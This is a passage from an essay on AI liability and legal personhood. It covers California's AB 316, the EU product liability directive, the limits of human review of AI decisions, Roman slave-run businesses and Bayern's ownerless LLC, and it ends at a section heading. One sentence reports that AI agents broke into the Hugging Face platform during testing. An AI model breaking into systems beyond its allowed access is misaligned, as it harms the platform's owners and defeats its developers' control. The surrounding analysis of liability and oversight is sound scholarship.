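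*The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) makes a secular case against AI personhood. It does not rule out artificial consciousness, but it argues that present neural networks are unlikely to have it. It adds that even if these systems were conscious, it would be the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood, partly because frontier systems increasingly work as swarms. This case depends partly on how current systems are built, so its supporters have some reason to accept periodic review.

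The sponsors also reply that somebody has to be answerable now, whatever AI turns out to be. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* responds that courts can already hold several parties responsible for one harm. That may be too optimistic. TechNet told Ohio's committee that product liability law already covers defective design, but Scott said it generally does not cover software, because software is not tangible property. If Scott is right, Ohio's law has a gap that Claggett could fill with the bill's liability clauses alone.

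## Does making a human liable ensure that a human supervises?

Liability gives people a reason to prevent expensive harm, but having a human check the AI's decisions is only one way to do that. The owner of the furniture shop could instead cap what her AI agent may spend or switch to a better system. She could also buy insurance or accept an occasional bad order. Her choice will depend mainly on how much of the harm she would have to pay for and how much checking costs.

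### Who pays when an AI causes harm

Contract law made the shopkeeper pay for the AI's order whether or not she had been careless. Injuries to strangers fall under other rules. The basic one, negligence, makes a person pay for harm she caused by failing to take reasonable care. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a bill on AI, gives the usual justification for this rule, that it compensates victims and motivates companies to invest in testing, monitoring and other precautions.

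An employer must also pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. This rule fits AI badly because it requires someone to have committed a wrong, and software that is not a legal person cannot be negligent. A shop must pay if its assistant carelessly drops a wardrobe on a customer, but if a warehouse robot drops it, the customer may have to prove that the shop or the robot's maker was careless. Treating AI as a tool can therefore make its user less liable when somebody gets hurt, although it tends to make her more liable in contract law. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose applying objective standards of conduct to what an AI does and holding the people who build and deploy it responsible.

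Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product, often without proof of carelessness. American lawyers disagree about how far it covers software, as the hearings on Ohio's bill showed. The EU has just settled the question by statute.

None of these rules requires the AI to be a legal person. *Beyond Personhood* (Baeyaert, 2025) argues that lawmakers can assign liability without deciding what an AI is. It concedes, however, that these rules tend to require an identifiable defendant and a clear chain of causes, which may be missing when several companies' systems interact.

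### California's ban on blaming the AI

Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the claimant from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The Assembly approved the final version by 78 votes to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025).

The Senate committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with this defence. In its example of a failed attempt, Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. AB 316 therefore confirms what courts were likely to do anyway, though it also saves claimants from arguing the point as AI systems become more independent.

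The law does not make anyone automatically liable. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had feared that it would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI behaved. The enacted text, reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, meets that objection by allowing evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. A developer cannot argue that it owes nothing because the AI acted on its own, but it can argue that no reasonable developer would have foreseen what the AI did. If a system often surprises its makers, the second argument may excuse them in many of the cases where the first would have. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which seems right.

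### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), goes further. It covers software and applies to products that reach the market or enter service after December 8, 2026. If an AI that controls a family's heating starts a fire, the family can claim from the manufacturer without proving carelessness. They must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. But if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link, and the family shows that it is likely, the court must presume it. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption.

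Several provisions help ensure that a victim has somebody to sue. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative is liable as well. A company that substantially modifies a product and puts it back on the market counts as its manufacturer. No contract can exclude the liability. A manufacturer also remains liable for bad software updates or missing safety updates for as long as it controls the product.

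The directive still leaves large gaps. Only human beings can claim, and only for death, injury, lost personal data or damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work. If the shopkeeper's AI orders 5,000 chairs instead of 500, her loss is purely financial, so the directive does not help her. A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that scientific knowledge did not yet allow anyone to discover the defect, although countries may remove this defence and Finland does. If the liable companies are insolvent, governments may compensate victims but do not have to.

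An EU directive needs national legislation to take effect between private parties, and much of that legislation is late. About four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three member states that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) criticizes Austria for not having sent a government bill to parliament by December 4. Until the late countries pass their laws, victims there will mostly have to rely on the old rules.

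The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help people who sue on the basis of fault, including fault by an AI's user. Its two main tools were a rebuttable presumption that the defendant's fault caused the AI's harmful output and court orders to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, according to European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal, and the formal notice followed on October 6, 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

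*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialists and Greens in the European Parliament called for a new liability law in an October 2026 debate, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face that summer. The centre-right's Arba Kokalari replied that the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, is already a full rulebook. The incident does point to a gap. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes concern about harm that agents cause during testing, and the product directive exempts a manufacturer from liability if it had neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. The company can be fined under the AI Act, but a fine does not compensate the victim.

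### How much care a liable person takes

Economists have a simple model of how liability affects precautions. Let x be what someone spends on care, p(x) the chance of harm at that level of care, and L the loss if harm occurs. Someone who must pay for all of the harm chooses x to minimise

x + p(x)L.

This is also the total cost to society, so the liable person spends the right amount. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that she spends too little if her wealth, w, is less than L. A court cannot take more than she has, so she minimises x + p(x)w instead. Lawyers call such a person judgment-proof.

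Suppose the possible loss is $1,000,000 and the chance of harm is p(x) = 100/(1,000 + x), where x is the number of dollars spent on care. With no care the chance is 10%, and each further dollar reduces it by less than the last. Someone with wealth w does best to spend 10√w − 1,000 dollars, or nothing if that amount is negative. Anyone with $1,000,000 or more does best to spend the amount that is right for the full loss, since a court will never take more than the loss.

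| Wealth a court can reach | Spending on care | Chance of harm | Care plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 or more | $9,000 | 1% | $19,000 |
| $250,000 | $4,000 | 2% | $24,000 |
| $40,000 | $1,000 | 5% | $51,000 |
| $10,000 or less | $0 | 10% | $100,000 |

The furniture company with $5,000 and the kind of penniless AI entity that worries Brakel would both be in the bottom row. A large developer would be higher, but it too becomes judgment-proof if the harm is big enough.

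The table assumes that the owner pays whenever there is harm. Under negligence she pays only if she was careless, which gives her more reason to take care. If courts treat $9,000 as reasonable care, an owner who spends that much owes nothing. An owner with $250,000 who spends only $4,000 faces an expected payment of $5,000, for the same total of $9,000. Anyone with more than $250,000, a quarter of the loss, will therefore take full care. This depends on whether a court can tell if she took care, which is easy when a guard rail is missing and much harder when a reviewer clicked "approve" without reading.

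Liability weakens when victims don't sue, in the same way as when defendants can't pay in full. If only one victim in twenty sues, a $1,000,000 loss costs even a rich defendant $50,000 on average, and she will spend about $1,200 on care instead of $9,000.

### The cost of checking every decision

An owner who can afford to pay for every mistake, and does pay, may still decide not to supervise. Suppose a large furniture chain's AI makes 10,000 decisions a day about orders, prices and refunds, and a person needs two minutes to check each one. Checking them all takes about 333 hours, which costs roughly $13,300 a day at $40 an hour. If one decision in 1,000 is a mistake and the average mistake costs $500, checking everything saves at most $5,000 a day, less than half of what it costs.

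On these figures, the expected loss from each decision is 50 cents, enough to pay for 45 seconds of a reviewer's time. If the AI improves until only one decision in 10,000 goes wrong, the expected loss falls to 5 cents, enough for 4.5 seconds. Liability therefore makes less human checking worthwhile as the AI improves, unless the remaining mistakes become much more expensive.

The chain would still have good reason to check some decisions. If 200 large orders account for half the expected loss, checking them takes less than seven hours, costs about $270 and could save up to $2,500. The chain might also use a second AI to look for unusual orders among the rest. In the economic model, this is how liability should work, because only the costs of harm and precaution matter and human involvement has no value in itself. People who want humans to make the decisions for reasons beyond avoiding expensive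 errors need a different rule.

### Rules that require a human reviewer

Legislators can require human review directly. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires that people be able to effectively oversee high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 for most uses and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

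Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies. Some forbade fully automated decisions, some required that officials keep discretion to override the software, and some required "meaningful" human involvement. Green compared the policies' assumptions with research on how people use automated advice and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. Worse, a human's presence can make a faulty system look acceptable. Green would require agencies to show, before adopting a system, that it is suitable and that the proposed form of oversight works.

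Experiments published since then mostly support this pessimism. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. The radiologists may have been less careful than at work because no patient's health was at stake, but a gap this large among specialists is hard to dismiss.

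Paying people to be right seems to help, but it doesn't solve the problem. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and an AI assistant secretly set to give right or wrong answers. In the first experiment, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the assistant was right and fell by 15 when it was wrong. In a later experiment, participants earned money for each correct answer and found out immediately whether they were right. They did better overall, but a wrong assistant still lowered their accuracy.

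However, people do not always defer to AI. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal et al., 2023) found that professional radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement. Trusting an AI too much or too little is a failure of supervision, and either can lead a reviewer to introduce more errors than they catch. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro et al., 2024) combined 106 experiments and found that humans and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Adding the AI tended to improve results where the human was better, but adding the human tended to worsen them where the AI was better. If that pattern holds as AI improves, a company that wants fewer mistakes will have less and less reason to keep a human reviewer.

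### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

When many decisions require human review, the reviewers may spend almost no time on each. Many US states expect a doctor to examine a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In a 2023 investigation for ProPublica, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported that a program at the American health insurer Cigna compared each diagnosis with a list of approved tests and treatments and set aside the claims that did not match. Company doctors then signed the refusals in batches. Over two months in 2022, they refused more than 300,000 claims and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that it took ten seconds to submit 50 refusals.

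Cigna disputed the report, saying that the program speeds up payment for routine procedures and does not deny anyone care because the review happens after treatment. The program was a simple matching tool, not what most people now mean by AI. But the case is good evidence about review, because the doctors were qualified, identifiable and free in principle to disagree with the software, yet could not have formed an opinion in 1.2 seconds.

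The investigation also reported that Cigna had internally estimated that 5% of patients would appeal for one type of test, the same rate as the one victim in twenty in the model. A company that expects so few challenges has little financial reason to slow its doctors down.

### Do penalties make lawyers check?

Lawyers who use AI to write court documents are a useful test of whether personal liability leads people to check AI's work, because the conditions for checking are unusually good. The lawyer signs the document and is personally responsible for it, a citation takes minutes to look up, and the opposing side has a strong incentive to expose a false one.

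Judges have punished lawyers for AI-invented citations since at least 2023, and some penalties are now severe. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York federal judge ended a case as a sanction, then ordered the lawyer to pay almost $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered the problem. Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* describes a Florida lawyer whose filings contained at least 46 hallucinations, or material the AI had made up.

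*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the legal researcher Damien Charlotin has found 2,334 cases worldwide that cite AI-hallucinated material. The quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by late November. Charlotin mostly credits better AI tools for the decline and does not think there are many cases, all things considered.

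It is hard to tell from these figures whether penalties work, because nobody knows how many filings involve AI. The earlier rise may reflect wider use rather than carelessness, and sanctions may have contributed to the fall. Many of the people involved are also not lawyers. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), 64% of the entries concern people or companies without a lawyer, or lawyers representing themselves, and 18% concern lawyers or law firms. Some entries are only suspected errors. The count does show that hundreds of people each quarter still file documents without a check that would take minutes, three years after the first well-publicised fines.

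Exposure can also produce a merely cosmetic correction. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa (2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who admitted using AI to revise a brief without verifying the citations. The corrected version removed the quotation marks from the invented quotations but left the false descriptions of the cases.

### Moral crumple zones

The person who reviews an AI's work can also be blamed for failures she had little chance of preventing. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses its title term for a human who takes the blame when an automated system fails, and so protects the system and the company behind it. The term comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside.

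One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots reacted wrongly and stalled the aircraft. Much of the public discussion concerned the pilots' errors. Elish stresses that automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them at the worst possible moment. Blaming the pilots had some basis, but it drew attention away from the design that had made their mistakes likely. In a more recent example, the safety driver in Uber's fatal 2018 self-driving test pleaded guilty to endangerment, but prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber.

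Moral crumple zones are unfair to the person blamed, and they can weaken deterrence. A reviewer on an ordinary salary can't pay for a million-dollar loss, and she usually can't redesign the system or hire more reviewers. The company can do both, but it has less reason to if only she is liable.

The law partly prevents this. An employer is generally liable for an employee's negligent review, so a victim can usually collect from the company. The EU's product directive also says that a third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to the victim, so an AI's maker can't reduce what it owes by blaming the human who approved the decision. California's AB 316 is weaker here because it still allows evidence of others' comparative fault. The risk is greatest with criminal charges and professional discipline, which an employer cannot take over, and with reviewers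 who are independent contractors.

Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, argues that as AI systems set more of their own goals, the responsibility of developers and owners becomes purely formal and is no longer tied to who actually decides. Brensing takes this as a reason to give AI limited legal personality. The argument fairly describes the shopkeeper who never reads the orders. But purely formal responsibility can still be useful. An employer who pays for an employee's mistake may also have had no part in the decision, yet the payment compensates the victim and gives the employer a reason to change how the work is done. Making an AI entity liable would have these effects only if it had enough money to pay and someone cared about losing that money.

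### Paying, reviewing and refusing

The "responsible human" has three separate jobs, which are to pay for losses, review decisions and refuse some of them. She pays if the loss comes out of her own money. She reviews a decision if she has the time, knowledge and information to notice a mistake. She can refuse if she has the power to stop the decision and could bear the consequences of using it. People who argue that liability keeps humans in charge tend to treat these as one job held by one person.

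The shopkeeper who trades in her own name can pay for harm, review decisions and refuse them, at least until competitors who skip the checking undercut her. At Cigna, the company bore the financial risk while its doctors signed too quickly for any real review. Under the EU directive, a software maker may pay for a harmful decision that nobody at the company saw. Liability law mainly determines who pays, and it affects reviewing and refusing only if the person who pays finds them worth the money.

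The best evidence that personal liability can change how people run things comes from banking. Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, studied banks in New England between 1867 and 1880, when new laws protected a married woman's property from her husband's creditors. Bankers who married after the change had less to lose if their bank failed than those who had married before it, and their banks borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more in the depression of the 1870s. The effect was strongest where the wife came from a wealthy family, which is what the care model predicts when w goes down. The comparison is convincing because it is mostly between similar bankers, but these men ran their banks themselves and could change the lending policy whenever they wanted.

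Personal accountability may also help people resist automated advice. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), a laboratory study with a simulated flight task, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some participants that they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Those participants made fewer of the errors that come from relying on an automated aid. However, they had only a few tasks to watch, and feeling accountable doesn't give a reviewer with thousands of decisions a day more time to make them.

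Since 2016 the UK has tried to build this kind of accountability into large organisations. Under its Senior Managers Regime, each important area of a bank has a named executive, who can be fined personally for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach there. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, most of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved behaviour. This is fairly weak evidence, because the firms were answering their own regulator.

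A case from TSB Bank is closer to the problem of supervising AI. In 2018 the bank moved its customers to a new computer system that was not ready, and many of them could not use their accounts. In 2023 the regulator fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer, £81,620 for failing to ensure that the bank properly supervised the supplier running the system. Abarca had the authority to demand better evidence that the supplier was ready, so the penalty fell on someone who could have acted differently. The duty did not require Abarca to look at individual payments. A similar rule for AI could give a named executive good reason to test the system, limit its powers and shut it down if it failed, but almost all of its daily decisions could still go ahead without a human seeing them.

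## Did denying legal capacity keep slaves and other dependants out of business?

A bank executive who answers for thousands of payments that nobody looks at is in much the same position as a wealthy Roman whose slaves ran his businesses. Roman slaves could not own property, sue or be sued, but they managed shops, ships and banks, often with little supervision. Roman lawyers left slaves without legal personhood and worked out when an outsider who had dealt with a slave could collect the debt from the master, and how much.

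### A fund the slave ran and the master owned

In June AD 37, a slave named Hesychus lent 10,000 sesterces of his master's money to a grain dealer at Puteoli, a port near Naples, and took wheat stored in a public warehouse as security. The master was away, so Hesychus handled the loan himself. The borrower's written acknowledgement survives among the wax tablets of the Sulpicii, a family of local bankers.

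Wealthy Romans had social reasons for working through slaves. Aubert's *Productive Investments in Agriculture* says they kept most of their wealth in land and left tenants or agents, who might be free or enslaved, to make it productive. *Incomplete Organizations* (Hansmann, Kraakman and Squire, 2014) adds that the Romans thought trade demeaning, and that many slaves came from places such as Greece, where people looked down on it less. Legal incapacity also made slaves convenient, because whatever a slave acquired went to his master automatically, whereas a free agent generally acquired rights for himself and then had to transfer them.

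Under the oldest rules, however, a slave's contract gave the master rights but no duties. A wine merchant who sold to a slave on credit could not make anyone pay. Around the second century BC, the praetor (the magistrate in charge of civil lawsuits) began to allow creditors to sue the master.

Several of the new actions concerned the *peculium*, a fund that the slave managed but the master legally owned. *The Digest or Pandects* (Scott's translation, 1932), the emperor Justinian's sixth-century collection of older legal writings, gives the jurist Tubero's definition of the peculium as what a slave kept apart from his master's accounts with the master's permission, minus whatever he owed the master. It could include land, money owed by customers and other slaves, who might have funds of their own. Musicus Scurranus, a slave of the emperor Tiberius who worked for the treasury in Gaul, had 16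 slaves with him when he died in Rome, including a doctor and two cooks.

The jurist Ulpian thought that a master needed only a general idea of what was in a slave's fund, or peculium. He also thought that a slave could have a peculium without a formal grant, as long as the master had not taken it away.

### How much could a creditor collect?

Gaius, in *Gai Institvtiones or Institutes of Roman Law*, a second-century textbook, describes six ways to make a master pay for a slave's contract:

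- *De peculio* made the master liable up to the value of the peculium, even for a contract he had forbidden. The judge first subtracted whatever the slave owed the master.
- *De in rem verso* covered anything the slave had spent for the master's benefit. If a slave borrowed 10,000 sesterces and used 5,000 to pay one of his master's creditors, the master owed that 5,000 in full and the rest only as far as the peculium went.
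- *Quod iussu* made the master liable for the whole debt if he had authorised the contract, because the outsider had then relied on the master's credit.
- *Institoria* made him liable for the whole debt if he had appointed the slave to manage a shop or other business and the debt arose from that business.
- *Exercitoria* was the same rule for a slave whom he had appointed as captain of a ship.
- *Tributoria* applied to a master who knew that the slave was trading with the peculium. He had to share the trading stock and profits with the other creditors in proportion to their claims, so he lost his right to take what the slave owed him first.

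Suppose a slave deals in cloth. His whole fund is stock worth 100, and he owes a supplier 150. The table shows what the supplier can recover if the slave owes his master nothing, and if he also owes his master 50.

| What the master did | Action | Slave owes master nothing | Slave owes master 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only granted the fund | *De peculio* | 100 | 50 |
| Knew the slave was trading with it | *Tributoria* | 100 | 75 |
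| Gained 20 from the deal | *De in rem verso* and *de peculio* | 120 | 70 |
| Appointed the slave as manager | *Institoria* | 150 | 150 |
| Authorised the contract | *Quod iussu* | 150 | 150 |

The figure of 75 comes from dividing stock of 100 among claims of 200, so that the supplier and the master each get half of what the slave owes them. If the master only granted the fund, the supplier is in roughly the same position as the one who lost $15,000 on the burnt chairs because the furniture company had limited liability. If the master appointed the slave as manager, the master is liable for the debt with his whole fortune. Creditors understood the difference. Zwalve recounts in *Callistus's Case* that around AD 222 a man named Callistus asked the emperor Alexander Severus how he could sue a slave's owner for more than the peculium, after the owner had insisted that he was liable only up to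 that amount.

An appointed manager could bind his master only within the work he was appointed to do. If a slave appointed to buy oil sold some, the sale did not bind his master. Someone who lent money to a ship's captain for repairs had to check that the ship needed them, but not that the captain spent the money on them.

A separate rule covered harm to strangers. If a slave stole or damaged something, his master could either pay compensation or hand over the slave, and so never had to lose more than the slave was worth.

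These rules complicate the argument that liability encourages supervision. Abatino and Dari-Mattiacci (2020), in *Agency Problems and Organizational Costs in Slave-Run Businesses*, point out that a master's liability grew with his involvement. A master's safest course was often to hand over a fund and ask few questions. He still risked the fund, which gave him some reason to choose a capable slave and check the accounts. Some masters also accepted full liability, presumably because suppliers and lenders were then more willing to deal with their managers. But if owners owe more once they get involved, the law rewards them for not supervising. Ohio's bill has a milder version of this problem, because one of its ways to reach a parent company's money requires proof that the parent directly controlled the AI.

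### How large were slave-run businesses?

Technology lawyer Andrew Katz writes in *Intelligent Agents and Internet Commerce in Ancient Rome* (2008), an article for the Society for Computers and Law, that slaves conducted most Roman trade. Nobody has the figures to prove this, and historians disagree about how large individual businesses became.

The Italian legal historian Andrea Di Porto argued in 1984 that several masters could jointly own a slave, give him a fund (a peculium) and so run something close to a modern company. Critics reply that this imposes modern ideas on Rome, that nobody knows how common such ventures were, and that many jointly owned slaves were ordinary workers. Andreas Fleckner, one of the sceptics, accepts in his abstract in Legal History Blog's *Fleckner on Peculium* (2013) that a peculium let a master take part in business indirectly and at lower risk, but asks what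 role, if any, it played in Roman society.

Abatino and Dari-Mattiacci conclude that most slave-run businesses were small or medium-sized, and explain this by the cost of keeping watch. If each of n owners has to monitor every other owner at a cost of m, the total cost is

n(n − 1)m.

Two owners spend 2m, but ten spend 90m. Having slaves manage other slaves caused similar trouble, because the master might know nothing about what those at the lowest level were doing. Roman accounts were simple lists of debts and credits, and no independent auditor certified them. This explanation is plausible, but it rests mainly on economic theory and the problems jurists chose to discuss.

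Creditors had their own reasons to be cautious. They could not easily find out how much a fund held or how much of it the master would claim. Hansmann and colleagues also think the fund's creditors probably had to share it with the master's personal creditors, whereas a modern company's creditors have first claim on the company's assets. The surviving texts are unclear on this, and Di Porto took the opposite view.

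These limits on size came from poor information and weak protection for lenders, not from the slave's lack of legal capacity. A modern business run by an AI system has much better accounts, and if it operates through a company, it can borrow on ordinary terms.

### Serfs, hired-out slaves and married women

Russian serfs could not own land in their own names until 1848, and even then they needed their lord's consent. Some still built textile mills, and a few held serfs of their own, by putting the property in the lord's name. Tracy Dennison's *The Institutional Framework of Russian Serfdom* (2011) describes an estate of the Sheremetev family where officials recorded serfs' property and enforced contracts between them. Serfs benefited from this protection, but the lord could withdraw it at any time. When the mill owner Grachev bought his freedom from the Sheremetevs in 1795, he is said to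 have paid more than 130,000 roubles and given up his mill, his land and his serfs.

In the American South, enslaved people could not make binding contracts or own property. Most slave states also had statutes against "self-hire", in which a slave found his own customers or employer, paid his owner a fixed sum and kept the rest. Virginia restricted the practice as early as 1782. Self-hire still continued in the cities because it gave owners a steady income without having to supervise, employers a skilled worker, and slaves some money and independence.

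*In Search of the Promised Land* (2006), by John Hope Franklin and Loren Schweninger, follows Sally Thomas, an enslaved woman who ran a laundry in Nashville. She saved about $350 towards the price of her son James. Because she could not legally own anything, a white lawyer acted on her behalf and bought James in his own name.

Frederick Douglass's 1845 autobiography shows that a master could end such an arrangement. In 1838 Douglass agreed to pay his master, Hugh Auld, $3 a week and to find his own work in the Baltimore shipyards. A few months later he went to a religious meeting outside the city without asking, and Auld cancelled the agreement. Douglass escaped to the North within weeks.

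Under English common law, a married woman generally could not make contracts for herself, and her earnings belonged to her husband. But under the custom of London, which city officials wrote down in 1419, a wife who ran a trade without her husband's involvement could make contracts and was liable for her debts as if she were single. In 1765 the Court of King's Bench accepted that such a trader could go bankrupt in her own right.

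Londoners had therefore given these wives part of the legal capacity they lacked, and the liability that went with it. In a 2005 article, the historian Marjorie McIntosh found that fewer women claimed this status than earlier writers had assumed, and that one drawback was having to answer for their own debts. Other wives traded informally on their husbands' credit, and their husbands kept the legal right to the profits.

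### Who kept the final power?

In most of these arrangements, the owner, lord or husband controlled how far the dependant could trade. A Roman master could enlarge, reduce or take back at will the peculium, the fund he let a slave manage. He could also stop a slave from doing business for his shop by posting a notice outside, in plain letters where customers would see it. Outsiders had some protection if a master suddenly changed his mind. A Roman master was liable if he emptied the fund to cheat creditors. In the Hanafi school of Islamic law, a master who had authorised a slave to trade had to make any withdrawal of that permission known in the market.

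It is much harder to say how often masters used this power, because jurists wrote about what a master could do and hardly any accounts survive of what most masters did. Using it could also hurt the master. Hansmann and colleagues note that masters sometimes promised a slave freedom if he increased the fund by a set amount, and a master who took money from the fund would have destroyed that incentive. (Historians dispute how many slaves bought their freedom this way.) Auld reasserted his authority over Douglass and soon lost both him and his weekly $3 payments.

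This history supports part of the case for non-personhood. For centuries, owners kept title to businesses that other people ran, took most of the profits and could usually end the arrangement. In some households, Roman slaves grew rich and influential, but slave managers as a group never used their funds to take over from their masters.

Dependants who overthrew their masters tended to have military force, which was more useful to them than money. The mamluks of Egypt were soldiers whom rulers bought as slaves and usually freed after training. Any records their former owners had kept did not stop the mamluks from overthrowing the dynasty they served in 1250, and they governed Egypt until 1517.

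The same history gives little support to the idea that legal incapacity keeps owners making the decisions. Owners willingly delegated them because it was profitable. The American statutes are the closest thing to a direct test. Legislators expressly tried to stop slaves from running their own working lives, but largely failed in the cities because owners did not want the statutes enforced.

Incapacity did not always last, either. In Rome even an adult son could own nothing while his father lived, unless his father released him. According to Hansmann and colleagues, soldiers gained control of their military earnings under Augustus, including the right to leave them by will, and later emperors extended this to veterans and civil servants. Parliament gave married women in England control of their property in stages, mainly through acts of 1870 and 1882. In both cases lawmakers gave a legal right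 to people who were already earning and managing money. Many of the women had campaigned for the change, and emperors needed their soldiers' loyalty.

### Can lawyers compare software with slaves?

Katz proposed a version of the peculium for software that trades online. The owner would register a program and set aside a fund backed by a bank or insurer. The owner's liability on the program's contracts would then be limited to the fund, except in cases such as fraud or dangerous goods that injure someone. The owner of an unregistered program would have no such limit.

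The register would show the size of the fund and the claims that might still arise against it. If a program had a fund of £10,000 and outstanding deals that could cost it £6,000, the next supplier would know that only £4,000 was free. This would remove two weaknesses of the Roman system, in which a creditor had to guess what the fund held and the master could draw on it before the creditor was paid.

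According to *From Slaves to Synths* (Chesterman 2026), the legal philosopher Ugo Pagallo drew the same comparison in *The Laws of Robots* (2013) and called the peculium a "proto-limited liability company". The description fits cases where the master only granted a fund, but not cases where he appointed a manager and owed the whole debt.

Chesterman is not persuaded that Roman law adds much to the case, because lawmakers can already create a company or a special fund for an AI system if they want one, and laws abandoned along with slavery are a poor reason to do so. Chesterman would instead strengthen existing liability rules and require financial security against possible harm. The two lawyers are closer on financial security than they seem, since a fund backed by an insurer is one form of it.

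There is also a moral objection to comparing AI with slaves. Some supporters of AI personhood liken it to emancipation, but Chesterman warns that this can trivialise the achievement of human rights and ignores the difference between having feelings and simulating them. The warning also applies to the peculium, because a lawyer who admires it as a clever commercial device can easily forget that the manager was a person whom his master could beat or sell.

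The cruelty of slavery is a strong reason not to use it as a model, but a weaker reason not to study it as evidence. Historians can ask what happened when the people running a business had no legal capacity without suggesting that software resembles them. But the cruelty also limits what the evidence can prove. Abatino and Dari-Mattiacci note that Roman masters could readily use force to discipline their managers, and American owners could sell a slave's children and call on the state to hunt down runaways. The rule that slaves could not own property may therefore have contributed little to their owners' control.

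AI systems also differ from slaves in other ways. Katz observed in 2008 that a program could not die, marry, go free or respond to punishments and incentives, though it could reproduce. Developers now use rewards to shape AI systems during training, but that is very different from promising a slave his freedom if the shop does well. A master also bought one manager at a time, whereas a company can run thousands of copies of the same AI system, which may all make the same mistake.

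The most important difference may be that a Roman owner could replace the slave who ran his shop. He could appoint another slave, employ a freedman or run it himself, and his competitors relied on people of broadly similar ability. The owner of an AI-run business, like the shopkeeper who could not afford to switch off her AI agent, may have no such substitute.

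## Can a company exist with no human members?

Since 2014 Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued that American law allows software to run a business that has no owner. Every slave-run business in Rome, by contrast, had an owner whom creditors could pursue. The ownerless business would be a limited liability company (LLC), a type of company whose owners are called members and set most of its rules in a contract called the operating agreement. If Bayern is right, an AI's earnings could go to a company that nobody owns, and denying AI legal personhood would not guarantee that people receive those earnings.

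Having no owners is not in itself unusual. In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) notes that a California nonprofit corporation may have no members. Such a corporation still has a board of human directors, which Bayern's company would not have.

### Bayern's four steps

Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out the method in four steps. Suppose the owner of the furniture shop wants to leave the business to her AI agent:

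1. She forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever the software decides.
3. She transfers to the company the computers that run the software and any rights she owns in it.
4. She withdraws as a member, and nobody replaces her.

Under Bayern's method, the AI never becomes a member or a manager, and the company owns the chairs, the money and the AI's software. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* (Rhee, 2025) suggests that lawmakers could make AI a legal person so that it could be a member or manager itself, but Bayern's method requires no new law. Courts enforce operating agreements, including those that pay an owner according to a formula that only a computer has worked out. If the agreement requires the company to follow the software, the software's decisions bind the company. The AI can then in effect buy, sell and sue,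 although legally the company does all three.

The software does not have to be very intelligent. Bayern's examples include a simple program that brokers cloud computing. However, the software would need some way to hire a lawyer, or the company would lose every lawsuit by default.

Most lawyers would accept the first three steps, although even the one-member company was controversial a few generations ago. Lauren Scholz, a colleague of Bayern's, has argued that contracts deferring to algorithms may be too indefinite to enforce. Bayern replies that courts enforce much vaguer agreements, and that the drafter can always add detail. The main dispute is about the fourth step.

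### When the last member leaves
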